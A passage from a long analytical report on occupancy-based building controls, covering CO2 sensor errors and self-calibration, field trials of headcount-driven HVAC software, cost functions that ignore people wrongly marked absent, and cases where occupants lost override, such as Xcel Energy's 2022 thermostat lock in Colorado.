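The 2010 survey added more buildings, bringing the total to 208 sensors in 34 buildings. The researchers tested 90 of the sensors with gas of known concentrations. California requires manufacturers to certify that a sensor will stay within 75 ppm of the true value for five years. At 1,010 ppm, close to the level where many controllers increase the airflow, the sensors performed as follows.

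| Error in either direction | Share of the 90 sensors |
|---|---|
| More than 75 ppm | 40 percent |
| More than 100 ppm | 31 percent |
| More than 200 ppm | 19 percent |
| More than 300 ppm | 13 percent |

The average error was only 9 ppm too low because high and low readings cancelled out, but the people in any particular room depend on one sensor. In the survey's data, nine sensors read more than 200 ppm too low and eight read more than 200 ppm too high. One sensor in ten would therefore have left the example classroom with even less air than the table shows.

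Newer sensors were more accurate in some rooms. Chan and colleagues installed 21 sensors (three of each of seven models) in each of three rooms, an office, a conference room and a classroom, and compared them with a reference instrument for two years from March 2015. The average error was about 7 percent, against 14 to 16 percent in the earlier survey. From these results, they predicted that 24 percent of the office sensors would be off by more than 75 ppm at 1,000 ppm. For the classroom, where carbon dioxide regularly exceeded 2,000 ppm, they predicted 44 percent, no better than in 2010.

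That test also left out errors caused by sensor placement, because the researchers mounted the sensors right beside the reference instrument. Exhaled breath contains about 50,000 ppm of CO2, so a sensor next to someone's chair can read far higher than one across the room. When Fisk and colleagues measured CO2 at several points on the walls of six meeting rooms, the averages over a single meeting differed by 43 to 242 ppm within a room. Fonollosa (2026), in *Where you put your CO2 sensor in a classroom can matter more*, reported on measurements in primary schools and university classrooms in Catalonia and concluded that a sensor's position can matter more than the choice of sensor model.

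Small sensor errors may not matter much. Chan and colleagues simulated a crowded small office whose sensor read 100 ppm too low. Average carbon dioxide during occupied hours rose by about 3 percent, and energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation fell by 0.6 percent. The simulated building often brought in extra outdoor air to cool itself, which probably hid part of the effect. A building in a harsher climate, or one without that cooling equipment, would depend more on the sensor.

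### Sensors that correct themselves

Many CO2 sensors recalibrate themselves. They treat the lowest concentration measured over several days or weeks as outdoor air, at about 400 ppm, and adjust their scale to match. This works well in an office that empties every night. In the 2010 survey, 14 percent of the self-calibrating sensors were off by more than 100 ppm at 1,010 ppm, compared with 54 percent of the others.

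The method assumes that the room will sometimes be empty for long enough to fill with fresh air. If the CO2 concentration in a busy hospital ward never falls below 600 ppm, the sensor will treat 600 as 400 and read about 200 ppm too low from then on. Chan and colleagues note that buildings occupied around the clock, such as hospitals and call centres, need a different type of sensor.

Poor ventilation can cause the same error even in a room that empties. Chan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some classrooms stayed above 1,000 ppm all night. A self-calibrating sensor in such a room could come to treat 1,000 ppm as fresh air. The controller would then supply too little air, which would prolong the poor ventilation.

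### Why nobody corrects the controller

ACHE could learn from its owner's corrections, but a ventilation controller rarely receives any. Someone who feels cold can turn up the thermostat, but poor ventilation is harder to notice. Carbon dioxide has no smell, and people who have been in a stuffy room for an hour have usually got used to its odour. A pupil with a headache by three o'clock may blame the noise or a bad night's sleep. If she does suspect the air, she can perhaps open a window, but few classrooms have a control for increasing the ventilation.

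Chan and colleagues cite studies in which office workers with less outdoor air were, on average, less satisfied with the air and reported more symptoms such as headaches. But researchers find this pattern by comparing many people in many buildings, so a single worker can't infer from it that the sensor on her wall is wrong.

People's impressions of air freshness can be unreliable. For *An Experimental Investigation of Occupancy-Based Energy-Efficient Control of Commercial Building Indoor Climate*, Brooks, Goyal and colleagues surveyed the occupants of a Florida university building twice before introducing a new controller. The average freshness rating rose from 1.64 to 2.70 between the surveys, although the old controller was running both times. The groups of respondents differed slightly, and the researchers were still installing equipment during the first survey, which may have affected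 the ratings. An engineer relying on such ratings could easily miss a real change in the air supply or infer one that had not happened.

Maintenance staff may not notice either. No facility manager in the 2010 survey reported recalibrating a sensor after installation. The researchers tested nine of the worst sensors in the laboratory and found that four barely responded to carbon dioxide, if at all. All four were about 13 years old and had still been in use. A thermostat that had stopped responding to temperature would be unlikely to have stayed in use that long, because somebody would have complained.

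### What too little air does to people

The best evidence here on illness comes from a two-year study of California elementary school classrooms. In *Demand Controlled Ventilation and Classroom Ventilation*, Fisk, Mendell and colleagues (2012) found that each additional litre of outdoor air per second per person was associated with 1.6 percent less absence due to illness. They estimated that raising average ventilation to the required level would reduce such absence by 3.4 percent. Schools would spend $6.2 million more on energy but receive $33 million more in state funding, which depends on attendance.

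The researchers adjusted for income, grade level, class size and other differences, but they did not change the ventilation themselves. Better-ventilated classrooms may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. They recommended intervention studies to confirm the result.

If the association is causal, the harm would be hard to notice. In the classroom example, the low sensor reduces ventilation by 2.2 litres per second per person, which would raise illness absence by about 3.5 percent. If each of the 30 people normally misses five days a year through illness, the class would lose about five extra days a year in total, which a teacher could not distinguish from the effect of an ordinary bad winter.

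The evidence on infection is less direct. Carbon dioxide indicates how much exhaled air has accumulated, and exhaled air can carry viruses and bacteria, so Fonollosa treats it as a practical proxy for the risk of airborne transmission. But the sensor can't detect whether anyone in the room is infectious. One study that Fisk and colleagues cite found more respiratory disease in a jail where carbon dioxide was higher. The jail was also overcrowded, so it is hard to separate the effect of poor ventilation from that of close contact.

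Controlled experiments provide firmer evidence of short-term effects on thinking. Chan and colleagues cite some experiments in which people made worse decisions at higher carbon dioxide concentrations, and others in which they did so with less ventilation. They also cite modelling that suggests only small increases in the risk of chronic illnesses such as cancer.

### The case for counting people

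Heating and cooling outdoor air, including air that leaks in, accounts for about 9 percent of the energy that US commercial buildings use, according to the 2012 report by Fisk and colleagues. Ventilating empty rooms as if they were full wastes much of that energy. Fixed rates are often wrong for occupied rooms too. Chan and colleagues found from earlier measurements that California offices commonly get about twice the outdoor air that the state's code requires, and schools about half.

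In their simulations, demand-controlled ventilation saved about 10 percent of heating, cooling and ventilation energy in densely occupied buildings that had previously just met the code. In schools that had received half the required air, it raised ventilation to the required level with roughly the same energy use, because the extra air went to rooms when people were in them. Even with a mediocre sensor, a school with such a system could easily have better air than before. The 25 percent shortage in the classroom example would still give pupils more air than a fixed supply at half the required rate.

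Brooks and colleagues ran their controller in 12 rooms in Florida for six days in April 2013 and compared each day with a day of similar weather under the old controller. Energy use fell by 37 percent overall. It rose in some rooms because the old controller had been supplying too little outdoor air and the new one corrected this.

The researchers' system used motion sensors, which can't count people. Whenever a sensor detected anyone, the controller set ventilation for the number of people the room was designed to hold. This is a conservative default for a small office, where one person gets enough air for two or more, but it doesn't help when a room holds more people than planned. Carbon dioxide exceeded 1,000 ppm only once during the test, in a busy conference room at about seven in the evening. The researchers suspected that an unusually large group was meeting there.

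The controller reduced the airflow after only five minutes without a detection, so it probably missed some people who were sitting still. But separate sensors measured carbon dioxide throughout, and they would have shown a serious shortage of fresh air even if nobody complained. Their readings are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of complaints in the Marriott hotels, although the trial lasted only six days.

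People counters avoid sensor drift, but they make counting errors. Chan and colleagues found that if counting were the only source of error, an infrared beam at a conference room's single door would keep the airflow within about 10 percent of the correct rate, and an infrared camera at a building's double doors would keep it within about 20 percent.

### Pollutants that do not come from people

Carpets, furniture and building materials give off substances such as formaldehyde whether or not anyone is there. When few people are present, carbon dioxide stays low and the controller reduces the airflow, so these substances build up. This is a side effect because the controller's objective includes only carbon dioxide.

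Chan and colleagues simulated a pollutant that the building emits at a constant rate. Compared with a fixed air supply that met the code, demand-controlled ventilation raised the pollutant's average concentration by about 10 percent or less in schools and larger offices, by 10 to 20 percent in small offices and by 20 to 30 percent in shops. The concentration rarely exceeded the limit the researchers had chosen, and did so only early in the morning, after the pollutant had accumulated overnight.

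California limits the problem by requiring a minimum airflow for each square metre of floor, however few people are present. The 2013 code allowed this minimum to fall to a quarter, averaged over two hours, when sensors detected no one in a room during working hours. For the classroom in the example, that would be about 12.5 litres per second. If a motion sensor missed ten pupils sitting a silent exam, carbon dioxide at that airflow would rise from 400 to about 1,250 ppm in an hour. The reduced minimum would slow the build-up enough to protect them during a short test, but not through a long afternoon.

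### Laboratories and operating rooms

In some rooms, airflow protects people from hazards worse than stale air. A chemistry laboratory usually extracts more air than it supplies, so air flows in from the corridor and keeps vapours from drifting out. An operating room usually does the opposite, so air flows out and keeps airborne germs away from the patient's open wound.

The number of people present is a poor guide to how much air these rooms need. A leaking bottle gives off vapour even in an empty laboratory, where a carbon dioxide sensor would still indicate fresh air. A setback must therefore keep enough airflow to dilute whatever the room may contain and maintain the direction of airflow through the doorway.

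Suppose a laboratory extracts 1,000 litres of air per second and supplies 900, so 100 flow in from the corridor. If the controller halves both rates at night, 50 still flow in. But if it halves the extraction and the supply damper sticks, the room receives 900 litres per second and extracts only 500, so the other 400 flow out into the corridor with any vapour they contain. That vapour could harm a cleaner in the corridor even if the controller was right that the laboratory was empty.

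Restoring the airflow when somebody enters doesn't protect that person immediately. If fresh air mixes evenly through the room and the leak has stopped, removing 99 percent of a vapour takes 4.6 air changes, which is 23 minutes at 12 changes an hour and 69 minutes at four. Someone who opens the laboratory in the morning would trigger the full airflow on walking in, then breathe the vapour while it cleared. Raising the airflow before the first person is due would avoid most of this exposure. Chan and colleagues did this in their simulations of ordinary buildings, following California's code by flushing each building for an hour before it opened. A schedule would not help a researcher who came in at three in the morning. She would need a vapour sensor with a warning outside the door, or a night-time airflow high enough to keep the room safe to enter.

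## Office controllers that learn from headcounts

Most offices heat, cool and ventilate on a fixed schedule. In a 12-floor building in downtown Washington, the air handlers, which supply each wing with conditioned air, ran from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, regardless of how many people came in. In July 2020, a commercial system began adjusting those hours based on headcounts. *Performance Evaluation of an Occupancy-Based HVAC Control System in an Office Building* reports a two-year evaluation of the system by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

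### Late starts and early closing in Washington

Cameras near the elevators counted people in and out of each wing. The vendor trained its proprietary models for two and a half months on these counts, temperatures, energy use and other building data. The system then changed four things:

1. It started each air handler as late as it could while still reaching the right temperature by the time set in the lease.
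2. It slowed the fans at lunchtime.
3. It slowed them again in the late afternoon, once people began to leave.
4. It shut an air handler down for the rest of the day once its floor had emptied, using the 15-minute rule described earlier.

In 2021 the average air handler ran 2 hours 35 minutes less each weekday. The pandemic had cut occupancy to about 5 percent of normal, so the researchers could not measure savings by comparing energy bills. Instead, they fitted a computer model to the building's 2019 bills and simulated a year of full occupancy.

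| Measure | Energy saved, whole building | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Later start | 2.6 percent | $9,775 |
| Slower fans at lunchtime | 0.07 percent | $461 |
| Slower fans in the late afternoon | 0.1 percent | $593 |
| Early shutdown | 3.4 percent | $12,875 |

An air handler can use either early shutdown or slower fans in the late afternoon, but not both. The total is 6.1 percent with early shutdown and 2.8 percent with slower fans.

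The higher figure comes from a simulation that shut the air handlers down at 4 p.m., although the building's normal hours ran until 6. In a full building, few floors would be empty at 4, so the rule would leave the air handlers on and most of that saving would disappear. If they did shut down at 4, everyone who worked until 6 would go without them for two hours. The researchers described early shutdown as a measure for the pandemic, so 2.8 percent is a better guide to an ordinary year. The software subscription cost $22,800 a year, so even the full saving of $23,111 would leave $311 a year towards the $48,425 installation cost.

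Three members of the building's staff gave the system an average rating of 4.2 out of 5. The researchers did not survey the people who worked on the floors or report how often a shutdown affected someone who was still there.

On 16 December 2021, the air handlers started between 6:55 and 7:55 a.m. and stopped between 2:15 and 6 p.m. Someone who arrived at 6:30 a.m. could have waited 85 minutes for air that the old timetable supplied from 6. Someone who came back from a long meeting at 3 p.m. might have found her floor's air handler off, and the rule as the researchers describe it would not have restarted it for her. Separate fan coils also heated and cooled the building, so she might have stayed warm while the air grew stale. She could adjust her thermostat, but only the building's staff could switch off the automatic schedule.

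The lunchtime measure affected people who ate at their desks. One air handler's fan slowed from about 80 to 60 percent of full speed between 11:20 a.m. and 12:45 p.m. Across the whole building, the measure would save less than $2 per working day. The researchers recommended that future products keep ventilation above acceptable minimums.

### The same software in federal buildings

*Field Validation of a Building Operating System Platform* (Pachuta, Dean and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the same product, Nantum, in four US federal buildings. The researchers had planned to survey occupants but dropped the survey because the pandemic had nearly emptied the buildings and the automatic controls were not running consistently. Neither evaluation therefore provides evidence from occupants.

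Their models predicted savings of 11 percent at a courthouse in Austin and 5.1 percent at an office building in Dallas. According to the Berkeley researchers, these buildings had previously started their equipment at about 3 a.m. Compared with a 6 a.m. start, the savings would have been about 3 percent, much as in Washington, and simply scheduling a later start could have achieved the rest.

In the Dallas model, starting later also gave the building less time to cool its walls and floors before the hottest hours. From July to September, this raised both peak electricity demand and total energy use. The algorithm's objective covered energy use during start-up but not the afternoon peak. The building's final schedule therefore left out the late start in those three months.

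One staff member complained that the controller started its lunchtime slowdown at the wrong time, when 6 of the 30 people in the building left. If one-fifth of the people in a full building leave at midday, they are probably going to lunch, but when only 30 people are in, the same fraction may be one team going home.

Of 21 staff in the focus groups, 20 would have kept the software's dashboard, but only 10 would have kept its automatic control. One participant would not use automatic control in a building with a laboratory, where the wrong temperature could ruin an experiment. Another advised testing new commands at the end of the day, so that staff could fix any failure before people arrived.

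The strictest limit on the software was a rule set during the pandemic by the agency that manages the buildings. Air handlers had to run for two hours before people arrived and two hours after they left. This ruled out the late start and the late-afternoon slowdown, whatever the headcounts were.

### Thirteen months in a southern office

Pang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls*, reported much larger savings from an office building in the southern United States. Floor mats counted people and PIR sensors detected presence. The building's control system used these readings to adjust temperature and ventilation in individual zones and across the whole system. Over 13 months, energy use fell by 43.48 percent on workdays and 55.47 percent on weekends and holidays, with no loss of thermal comfort or air quality.

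The Berkeley researchers' explanation of why other trials had saved more than theirs probably applies here too. The Washington system mostly changed the start and stop times of whole wings, whereas a system that controls individual zones can save energy in an empty room during working hours and still heat the occupied room next door. Savings also depend on how much energy the building used before. A building can save 55 percent on weekends only if it had been using a good deal of energy then, and a better timetable might have saved some of that without sensors.

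Combining two kinds of sensor may also have protected people from being missed. A mat registers someone who walks in and then sits still, and a PIR sensor can detect someone the mat missed. This helps if the controller treats a zone as empty only when neither sensor detects anyone.

The counts were accurate much of the time, especially when few people were present, but large errors became much more common at very high occupancy. This pattern is safer for heating than the reverse, because an error of one person matters most when only one person is there and the system could treat the room as empty. If the system counts 40 people when 50 are present, it still treats the room as occupied, but it may supply a fifth less fresh air than the room needs.

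The comfort result is good evidence about most people in the building, but it may not cover the few whom the sensors missed. Suppose 2 people out of 100 spend half of each day in rooms 4 °C too cold. The average deviation across the building is only 0.04 °C, and 99 percent of occupied hours are comfortable. Detecting the harm would require temperatures for each room and a record of who was there, independent of the controller's sensors.

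An office may not need to count people. In simulations for *Nationwide HVAC Energy-Saving Potential Quantification for Office Buildings with Occupant-Centric Controls*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that counting people added only a marginal benefit over detecting presence. A designer could therefore give every occupied room enough air for its full capacity, as Brooks and colleagues did in Florida, and accept slightly smaller savings. An undercount would then do no harm unless the controller detected no one in an occupied room.

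### What each kind of error costs

*A Systematic Approach for Exploring Tradeoffs in Predictive HVAC Control Systems*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the effects of false positives and false negatives separately. The researchers used 196 days of occupancy records from 235 university offices to simulate a controller that predicted an hour ahead whether each room would be occupied. They set its false positive and false negative rates at 5, 15 or 25 percent and varied how far an empty room's temperature could drift from its setpoint. They measured discomfort as miss time, much as Lu and colleagues had.

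| Change | Average effect |
|---|---|
| False positive rate from 25 to 15 percent | 7.3 percent less energy |
| False positive rate from 15 to 5 percent | 9.3 percent less energy |
| False negative rate from 25 to 15 percent | 5.3 fewer uncomfortable minutes a day (13.5 percent) |
| False negative rate from 15 to 5 percent | 5.1 fewer uncomfortable minutes a day (15.6 percent) |
| Permitted drift from 2 to 6 °C | 24 percent less energy |
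| Permitted drift from 6 °C to at least 10 °C | 28 percent less energy |

Letting room temperatures drift further saved much more energy than improving the predictions did. But the discomfort measure counts only minutes of discomfort, so a minute at 10 °C too cold counts the same as a minute at 2 °C too cold. A manager who relied on these figures would see the full energy saving from a wide setback but only part of the discomfort it causes.

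Prediction still outperformed simpler methods. With an allowed temperature drift of 6 °C, it used about 17 percent less energy than a fixed schedule from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and 20.8 percent less than a reactive controller that responded only after detecting people and allowed a 2 °C drift. People were uncomfortable for roughly 30 to 40 minutes a day with prediction, compared with 124 minutes with the fixed schedule and 213 with the reactive controller.

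The researchers took the 124 minutes to mean that people spent about two hours a day in their offices outside the schedule. This is hard to believe, because the rooms were occupied for 20.2 percent of the time, or 291 minutes a day, and two hours outside the schedule would make them busier at night (23 percent) than during the day (19 percent). The sensors may have recorded people who weren't there, or the measure may include time when rooms were still warming up after 6 a.m.

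The simulation also assumed that once someone was in a room, the sensors would detect them until they left. A false negative therefore meant only that the controller had failed to predict an arrival. The results exclude cases where someone reading quietly loses their heating, and probably understate the harm from false vacancies.

The researchers made errors more likely at unusual hours, because someone's presence is harder to predict when the room is usually empty. This concentrates the harm on a few people. An average of 5.3 minutes of discomfort per office per day adds up to about 1,250 minutes a day across 235 offices. If ten people who worked late had all of that discomfort, each would be uncomfortable for about two hours.

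### When "empty" removes the penalty

Controllers that optimize typically minimize a sum like this:

cost = energy + weight × occupied × discomfort

Here "occupied" is 1 if the system marks the room as occupied and 0 if it marks it as empty. Reinforcement-learning controllers typically try to maximize the negative of the same sum. Jain, Kalaimani and colleagues (2018), in *Using Personal Environmental Comfort Systems to Mitigate the Impact of Occupancy Prediction*, instead minimized energy while keeping a comfort index within limits. If those limits apply only when the room is forecast to be occupied, wrongly forecasting an empty room removes them too.

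Suppose a woman is working late on a winter evening, and the penalty is 20 cents an hour for each degree below 21 °C. The invented figures below are in cents per hour.

| Room temperature | Energy | Penalty if marked occupied | Total if marked occupied | Total if marked empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 19 °C | 25 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| 16 °C | 5 | 100 | 105 | 5 |

The cheapest temperature is 21 °C if the system marks the room as occupied, but 16 °C if it marks the room as empty, even though the woman is still at her desk. Raising the discomfort penalty to $20 per degree would not help her, because the system multiplies the penalty by zero when it marks the room as empty.

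A learning controller can make the effects of a missed occupant worse. If the sensor that missed a worker also supplies the training label, her cold evening enters the data as a success, with low energy use and no discomfort. Further training would then encourage the controller to repeat the same heating decisions.

One remedy is to replace the occupancy label with a probability, as Mozer's Neurothermostat did. In this example, the controller would set the temperature to 21 °C whenever the estimated probability that someone was there exceeded 37.5 percent. Doubling the discomfort penalty would lower that threshold to about 19 percent, so the weight the designer gives to comfort would again affect the temperature. The remedy fails if the estimate is badly wrong, as it may be for someone who sits still every evening.

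Another remedy is a limit that applies even when the room seems empty, like the one in the San Diego hotel. A minimum of 19 °C would cost an extra 20 cents an hour in a room that really was empty, but the woman would never be more than 2 degrees too cold.

Qaisar and colleagues tested how false "empty" labels affect an optimizing controller. They fed counts from five camera-based methods into the same simulated controller, which could relax the temperature whenever the count for a five-minute interval was zero. Two methods added software that tracks people from frame to frame (DeepSORT and ByteTrack), and two added an AI model to correct doubtful counts (LLaVA and DeepSeek). The last column gives the share of people who would be dissatisfied, as predicted by a standard comfort formula.

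| Counting method | Occupied frames read as empty, of 17,761 | Energy saved | Predicted dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed schedule) | n/a | n/a | 10.5 percent |
| Detector with DeepSORT | 1,907 | 13.8 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Detector alone | 1,685 | 11.4 percent | 12.1 percent |
| Detector with ByteTrack | 1,503 | 7.1 percent | 10.7 percent |
| Detector with LLaVA | 1,266 | 15.7 percent | 9.6 percent |
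| Detector with DeepSeek | 1,073 | 17.9 percent | 8.6 percent |

Among the three methods without an AI correction, those that missed people more often saved more energy but made the room less comfortable. DeepSORT also marked empty frames as occupied more often than any other method, which should have wasted energy, yet it saved almost twice as much as ByteTrack. Much of its extra saving therefore probably came from withholding heat while people were in the room. The AI corrections reduced both kinds of error, so they improved comfort and saved more energy.

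The simulation extended five days of video from one laboratory to a year, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The true counts also included only people the camera could see, so an estimate that missed a student behind a partition would be scored as correct. The controller's heating setpoint could never go below 60°F (15.6°C), which would protect the pipes but could still leave someone at a desk cold.

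### Heaters and fans at the desk

Another approach gives people some heating or cooling of their own. Jain and colleagues simulated a row of five offices in Ontario, with and without a desk device that combined a fan and a heater. The central controller used an occupancy forecast to plan ahead and updated the airflow every ten minutes, while the desk device responded to people every 30 seconds.

To create realistic forecasting errors, the researchers replaced each day's true occupancy record with a record from another day that differed from it by a chosen amount. They ran 15 such forecasts for each of 25 summer and 25 winter days. They counted a run as acceptable if, compared with a run using a perfect forecast, its energy use differed by no more than 20 kilowatt-hours and its discomfort by no more than 5 percentage points.

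When forecasts were wrong 20 percent of the time, 95 percent of runs were acceptable with the desk devices and 83 percent without. Without the devices, errors of this size could make the predictive controller perform worse than a fixed schedule. Fans worked better than heaters because moving air cools a person almost at once. On some winter days, the heaters were so slow that offices with desk devices did worse than those without.

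The simulated device responded to actual occupancy. A real one that relied on a motion sensor could miss the same motionless person that the central system missed. A manual switch would let that person turn the device on, but neither control would give them more fresh air.

When few people are in, the controller also lets the building run warmer in summer or cooler in winter, because the desk devices can make up the difference. This saves energy, but a cleaner or visitor without a device may be less comfortable than before.

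### AI products for building control

Drawing on a review of 56 field tests, Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) concluded in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* that predictive and reinforcement-learning control can each be expected to cut costs and emissions by 15 to 25 percent compared with conventional rules. Few buildings use either method. Siemens ended its project on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019.

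Smaller companies have continued this work. QCoefficient adjusts temperature setpoints in skyscrapers in Chicago and New York, and its chief executive says it can consistently cut electricity bills by 30 percent or more. Butlr, which sells camera-free occupancy sensors, advertises in *Beyond Occupancy* that peak crowding fell by 15 to 30 percent after a team used its data to rearrange an office. Butlr's figures are for crowded spaces, so they don't show how the system would treat someone alone on a floor.

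Henze and colleagues report that a few complaints from occupants, or one frustrated building operator, can end a project no matter how much energy it saves. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to avoid discomfort that people notice, but less reason to worry about stale air or about a night worker who puts on a coat and doesn't know whom to call.

In some field tests, learned or predictive controllers stayed within set limits. At the Swiss research institute Empa, a controller that used past measurements instead of a model of the building reliably kept to its limits while cutting costs. Such limits protect a person the sensors have missed only if they still apply in rooms the system has classified as empty.

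At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, predictive control of an office building's rooftop units cut the units' energy use by about 40 percent over 31 test days while keeping comfort satisfactory. The laboratory's engineers then studied the controller's behavior and wrote ordinary schedules that imitated it. These kept much of the saving and were far simpler, so staff could check in advance how the schedules would affect someone who stayed late.

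## Lost access and lost control in rooms, thermostats and lights

Offices can also use occupancy sensors and headcounts to decide which spaces people may use. A booking system may cancel a meeting-room reservation when a sensor detects nobody, and a manager may close a floor on days when few people come in. When such a decision is mistaken, people lose access to the space as well as its heating or light.

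### Released rooms and closed floors

Automatic release deals with people who book a room and don't turn up. Typically, if the sensor has detected nobody within 10 or 15 minutes of the start of the booking, the system cancels the booking and lists the room as free. This works fairly well even with a motion sensor, because people move a lot when they arrive.

A rule that keeps checking for occupancy throughout the booking is riskier. Suppose a man books a small room for an hour to read a contract. The sensor detects him when he enters at 2:00, but after 2:10 he hardly moves. The system releases the room at 2:25, and at 2:30 a colleague who has just booked it opens the door. She sees the mistake immediately, which rarely happens when a thermostat misses someone, but the booking is now hers and he may have to leave.

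A controller can also release a room that people still need, even when the sensor correctly detects that it is empty. This can happen when a group's previous meeting overruns by 20 minutes. A warning on their phones before the release, with a button to keep the room, would help both the group and the man with the contract.

Managers usually close a floor after weeks of counts, so missing one person seldom changes the decision. But even an accurate count can lead to harm. Suppose 12 people use the ninth floor on Fridays and the manager moves them to the eighth. This is a nuisance for 11 of them, but the twelfth uses a wheelchair and chose the ninth floor for its accessible toilet. The count doesn't record this. Once the floor has closed, its Friday count is zero, which makes the closure look justified. Similarly, a dim lamp in Mozer's house could score well by driving the reader into another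 room.

If a building connected its door locks to occupancy sensors, a false vacancy reading could lock a room that someone was still using. *Mitigating Risks from Smart Technology in School Buildings* (2023), a letter from the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General to the state's school building authority, lists door locks that work from a mobile device among the technologies schools may adopt. Fire codes generally require exit doors to open from the inside without a key, so a person inside should still be able to get out. But a night worker who went to the toilet could return to find her office locked with her coat, phone and medicine inside.

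### 22,000 locked thermostats in Colorado

When a controller misjudges occupancy, most people can correct it by moving, pressing a switch or adjusting the thermostat. The Harrogate guest could not, because no control was within her reach. Two larger cases, in Colorado and Massachusetts, show what happens when people have no override, although neither arose from inferred occupancy.

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90°F (32°C), the state's largest electricity company, Xcel Energy, adjusted and locked customers' smart thermostats. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found a message about an "energy emergency". He could not set the thermostat below 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, the company confirmed that the lock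 affected 22,000 customers and lasted for hours.

Xcel said the cause was a sudden equipment failure at Comanche 3, a 750-megawatt coal-fired power plant, when demand for air conditioning was heavy. A company vice president told CPR News (2022) that Xcel had no time to notify customers. Xcel had adjusted thermostats through the same programme 35 times in six years and had let households override the change each time.

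Xcel said the customers had all joined this programme, AC Rewards, voluntarily. They received a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year afterwards. Emmett Romine, another vice president, told Denver7 that they had also agreed to give up some control. Talarico said he had no idea this could include being locked out. CPR News pointed out that the programme's public website, which described it as a way to manage demand on "the hottest summer days", did not mention equipment failures.

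Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for Minnesota, which it gave to regulators in South Dakota, also provided for such locks. Customers could opt out of "Voluntary Events" at any time but not out of "Mandatory Events", which the company could call only after a formal alert that the grid could no longer meet its customers' expected needs. In *Data Request No. 2-5* (2019), Xcel also told the regulators that customers could not opt out of mandatory events. This makes it more likely that the Colorado lock was planned than improvised, but it doesn't establish what Colorado customers had accepted.

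Even a clear contract would not have informed everyone affected, because one person can enrol a thermostat that also controls the temperature for a partner, parent or lodger. In a follow-up report by Denver7, Thomas Nunley said he had never joined the programme or received any rewards, yet Xcel had locked his thermostat. More than a week later, he was still waiting for a supervisor to call him back. It is unclear from the report whether someone had enrolled his thermostat without his knowledge.

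### What the missing override was worth

Guidehouse's evaluation of the Colorado programme, included in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), shows how people used the override. In the summer of 2020, Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours. It cooled homes for two hours before each event and then raised each thermostat's setpoint by 4°F (2.2°C).

Guidehouse surveyed customers after three of these events. Only 44 percent of respondents knew an event had taken place. Of those, 44 percent had opted out, which is about 20 percent of all respondents. Most of those who opted out had noticed the event because their home got warmer, not because of a notification.

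If the same share had wanted to opt out in August 2022, the lock would have stopped about 4,400 of the 22,000 customers. The true number could have been higher, because the outage left little time to cool homes in advance.

The benefit to the grid was probably small compared with Comanche 3's lost output. If each adjusted thermostat reduced demand by one kilowatt, an invented but plausible figure, all 22,000 would have saved 22 megawatts, about 3 percent of the plant's capacity. The 4,400 customers who would have opted out account for 4.4 megawatts of that, or 0.6 percent of capacity.

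Those few megawatts could still have mattered if Xcel was about to cut power to whole neighbourhoods, because a blackout would have stopped air conditioning altogether. Neither CPR News nor Denver7 reported how close Colorado was to that point. Without such a threat, Xcel could have let the most uncomfortable customers opt out and still kept about four-fifths of the reduction.

Opting out is an imperfect sign of harm. At least a third of the customers Guidehouse surveyed on a day with no event still reported a change in comfort, so some people may opt out over very little. But a lock also keeps someone from opting out when illness makes heat dangerous for them.

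Some customers reported on social media that their homes had reached 88°F (31°C). Nobody appears to have checked these reports, but they are believable. If Xcel raised thermostat settings by 4°F, as it did in 2020, a household's usual setting of 84°F would have become 88°F, while Talarico's would have risen from about 75°F to 79°F. A home could also have become hotter than its setting if its air conditioner was already struggling to cool it.

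Guidehouse had suggested that Xcel Energy consider a temperature threshold, presumably a maximum indoor temperature during an event. In April 2022, Xcel committed to analyzing thresholds further that year and to communicating better about events. A firm limit would have protected people who could not override the thermostat, much as the San Diego hotel's limit on temperature drift protected guests whom the sensor missed.

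### What changed in Colorado

Romine told Denver7 that Xcel might call more events if the heat continued, and he agreed that communication should improve. The same report showed why notice matters. Talarico had a message on his thermostat, but Lisa Bledsoe, in Greeley, thought her air conditioner had broken when her home reached 80°F (27°C), and she paid $99 for a technician who found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, another Xcel programme, which turns air conditioners off and on remotely.

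In November 2022, Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* reported more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of the year but did not mention the lock. Over 1,000 had joined because the programme had begun to accept Nest thermostats. The update does not separate enrolments before and after 30 August, so it can't show whether the lock discouraged people from joining.

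Xcel's promises to customers are now broader. In May 2024, Google's help page for Xcel customers said that Xcel might call a "critical" event at any time of day, but that customers could stop participating at any time by changing the temperature. By August 2026, Xcel's enrolment page promised "complete control" and the right to "opt out of any event, any time". Read literally, that rules out locking thermostats again, though the full terms may contain an exception that the short enrolment page omits. Neither page mentions the events of 2022.

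Xcel may soon have more reason to use such programmes. According to *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, the company has projected a shortage of generating capacity and plans to cover part of it by changing when customers use electricity.

### The school that could not turn off its lights

Minnechaug Regional High School in Wilbraham, Massachusetts, installed a lighting system to save energy. The system failed on 24 August 2021 and left roughly 7,000 lights on around the clock, according to NBC Boston's *The Lights Have Been On At a Massachusetts School*. Staff did not regain full control until February 2023.

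According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, the district installed a networked lighting system from Fifth Light Technology when it rebuilt the school in 2012. Malware corrupted the server that ran the system, and the lights defaulted to on. The school had no administrative access to the server, no backup software to restore it and no override switch.

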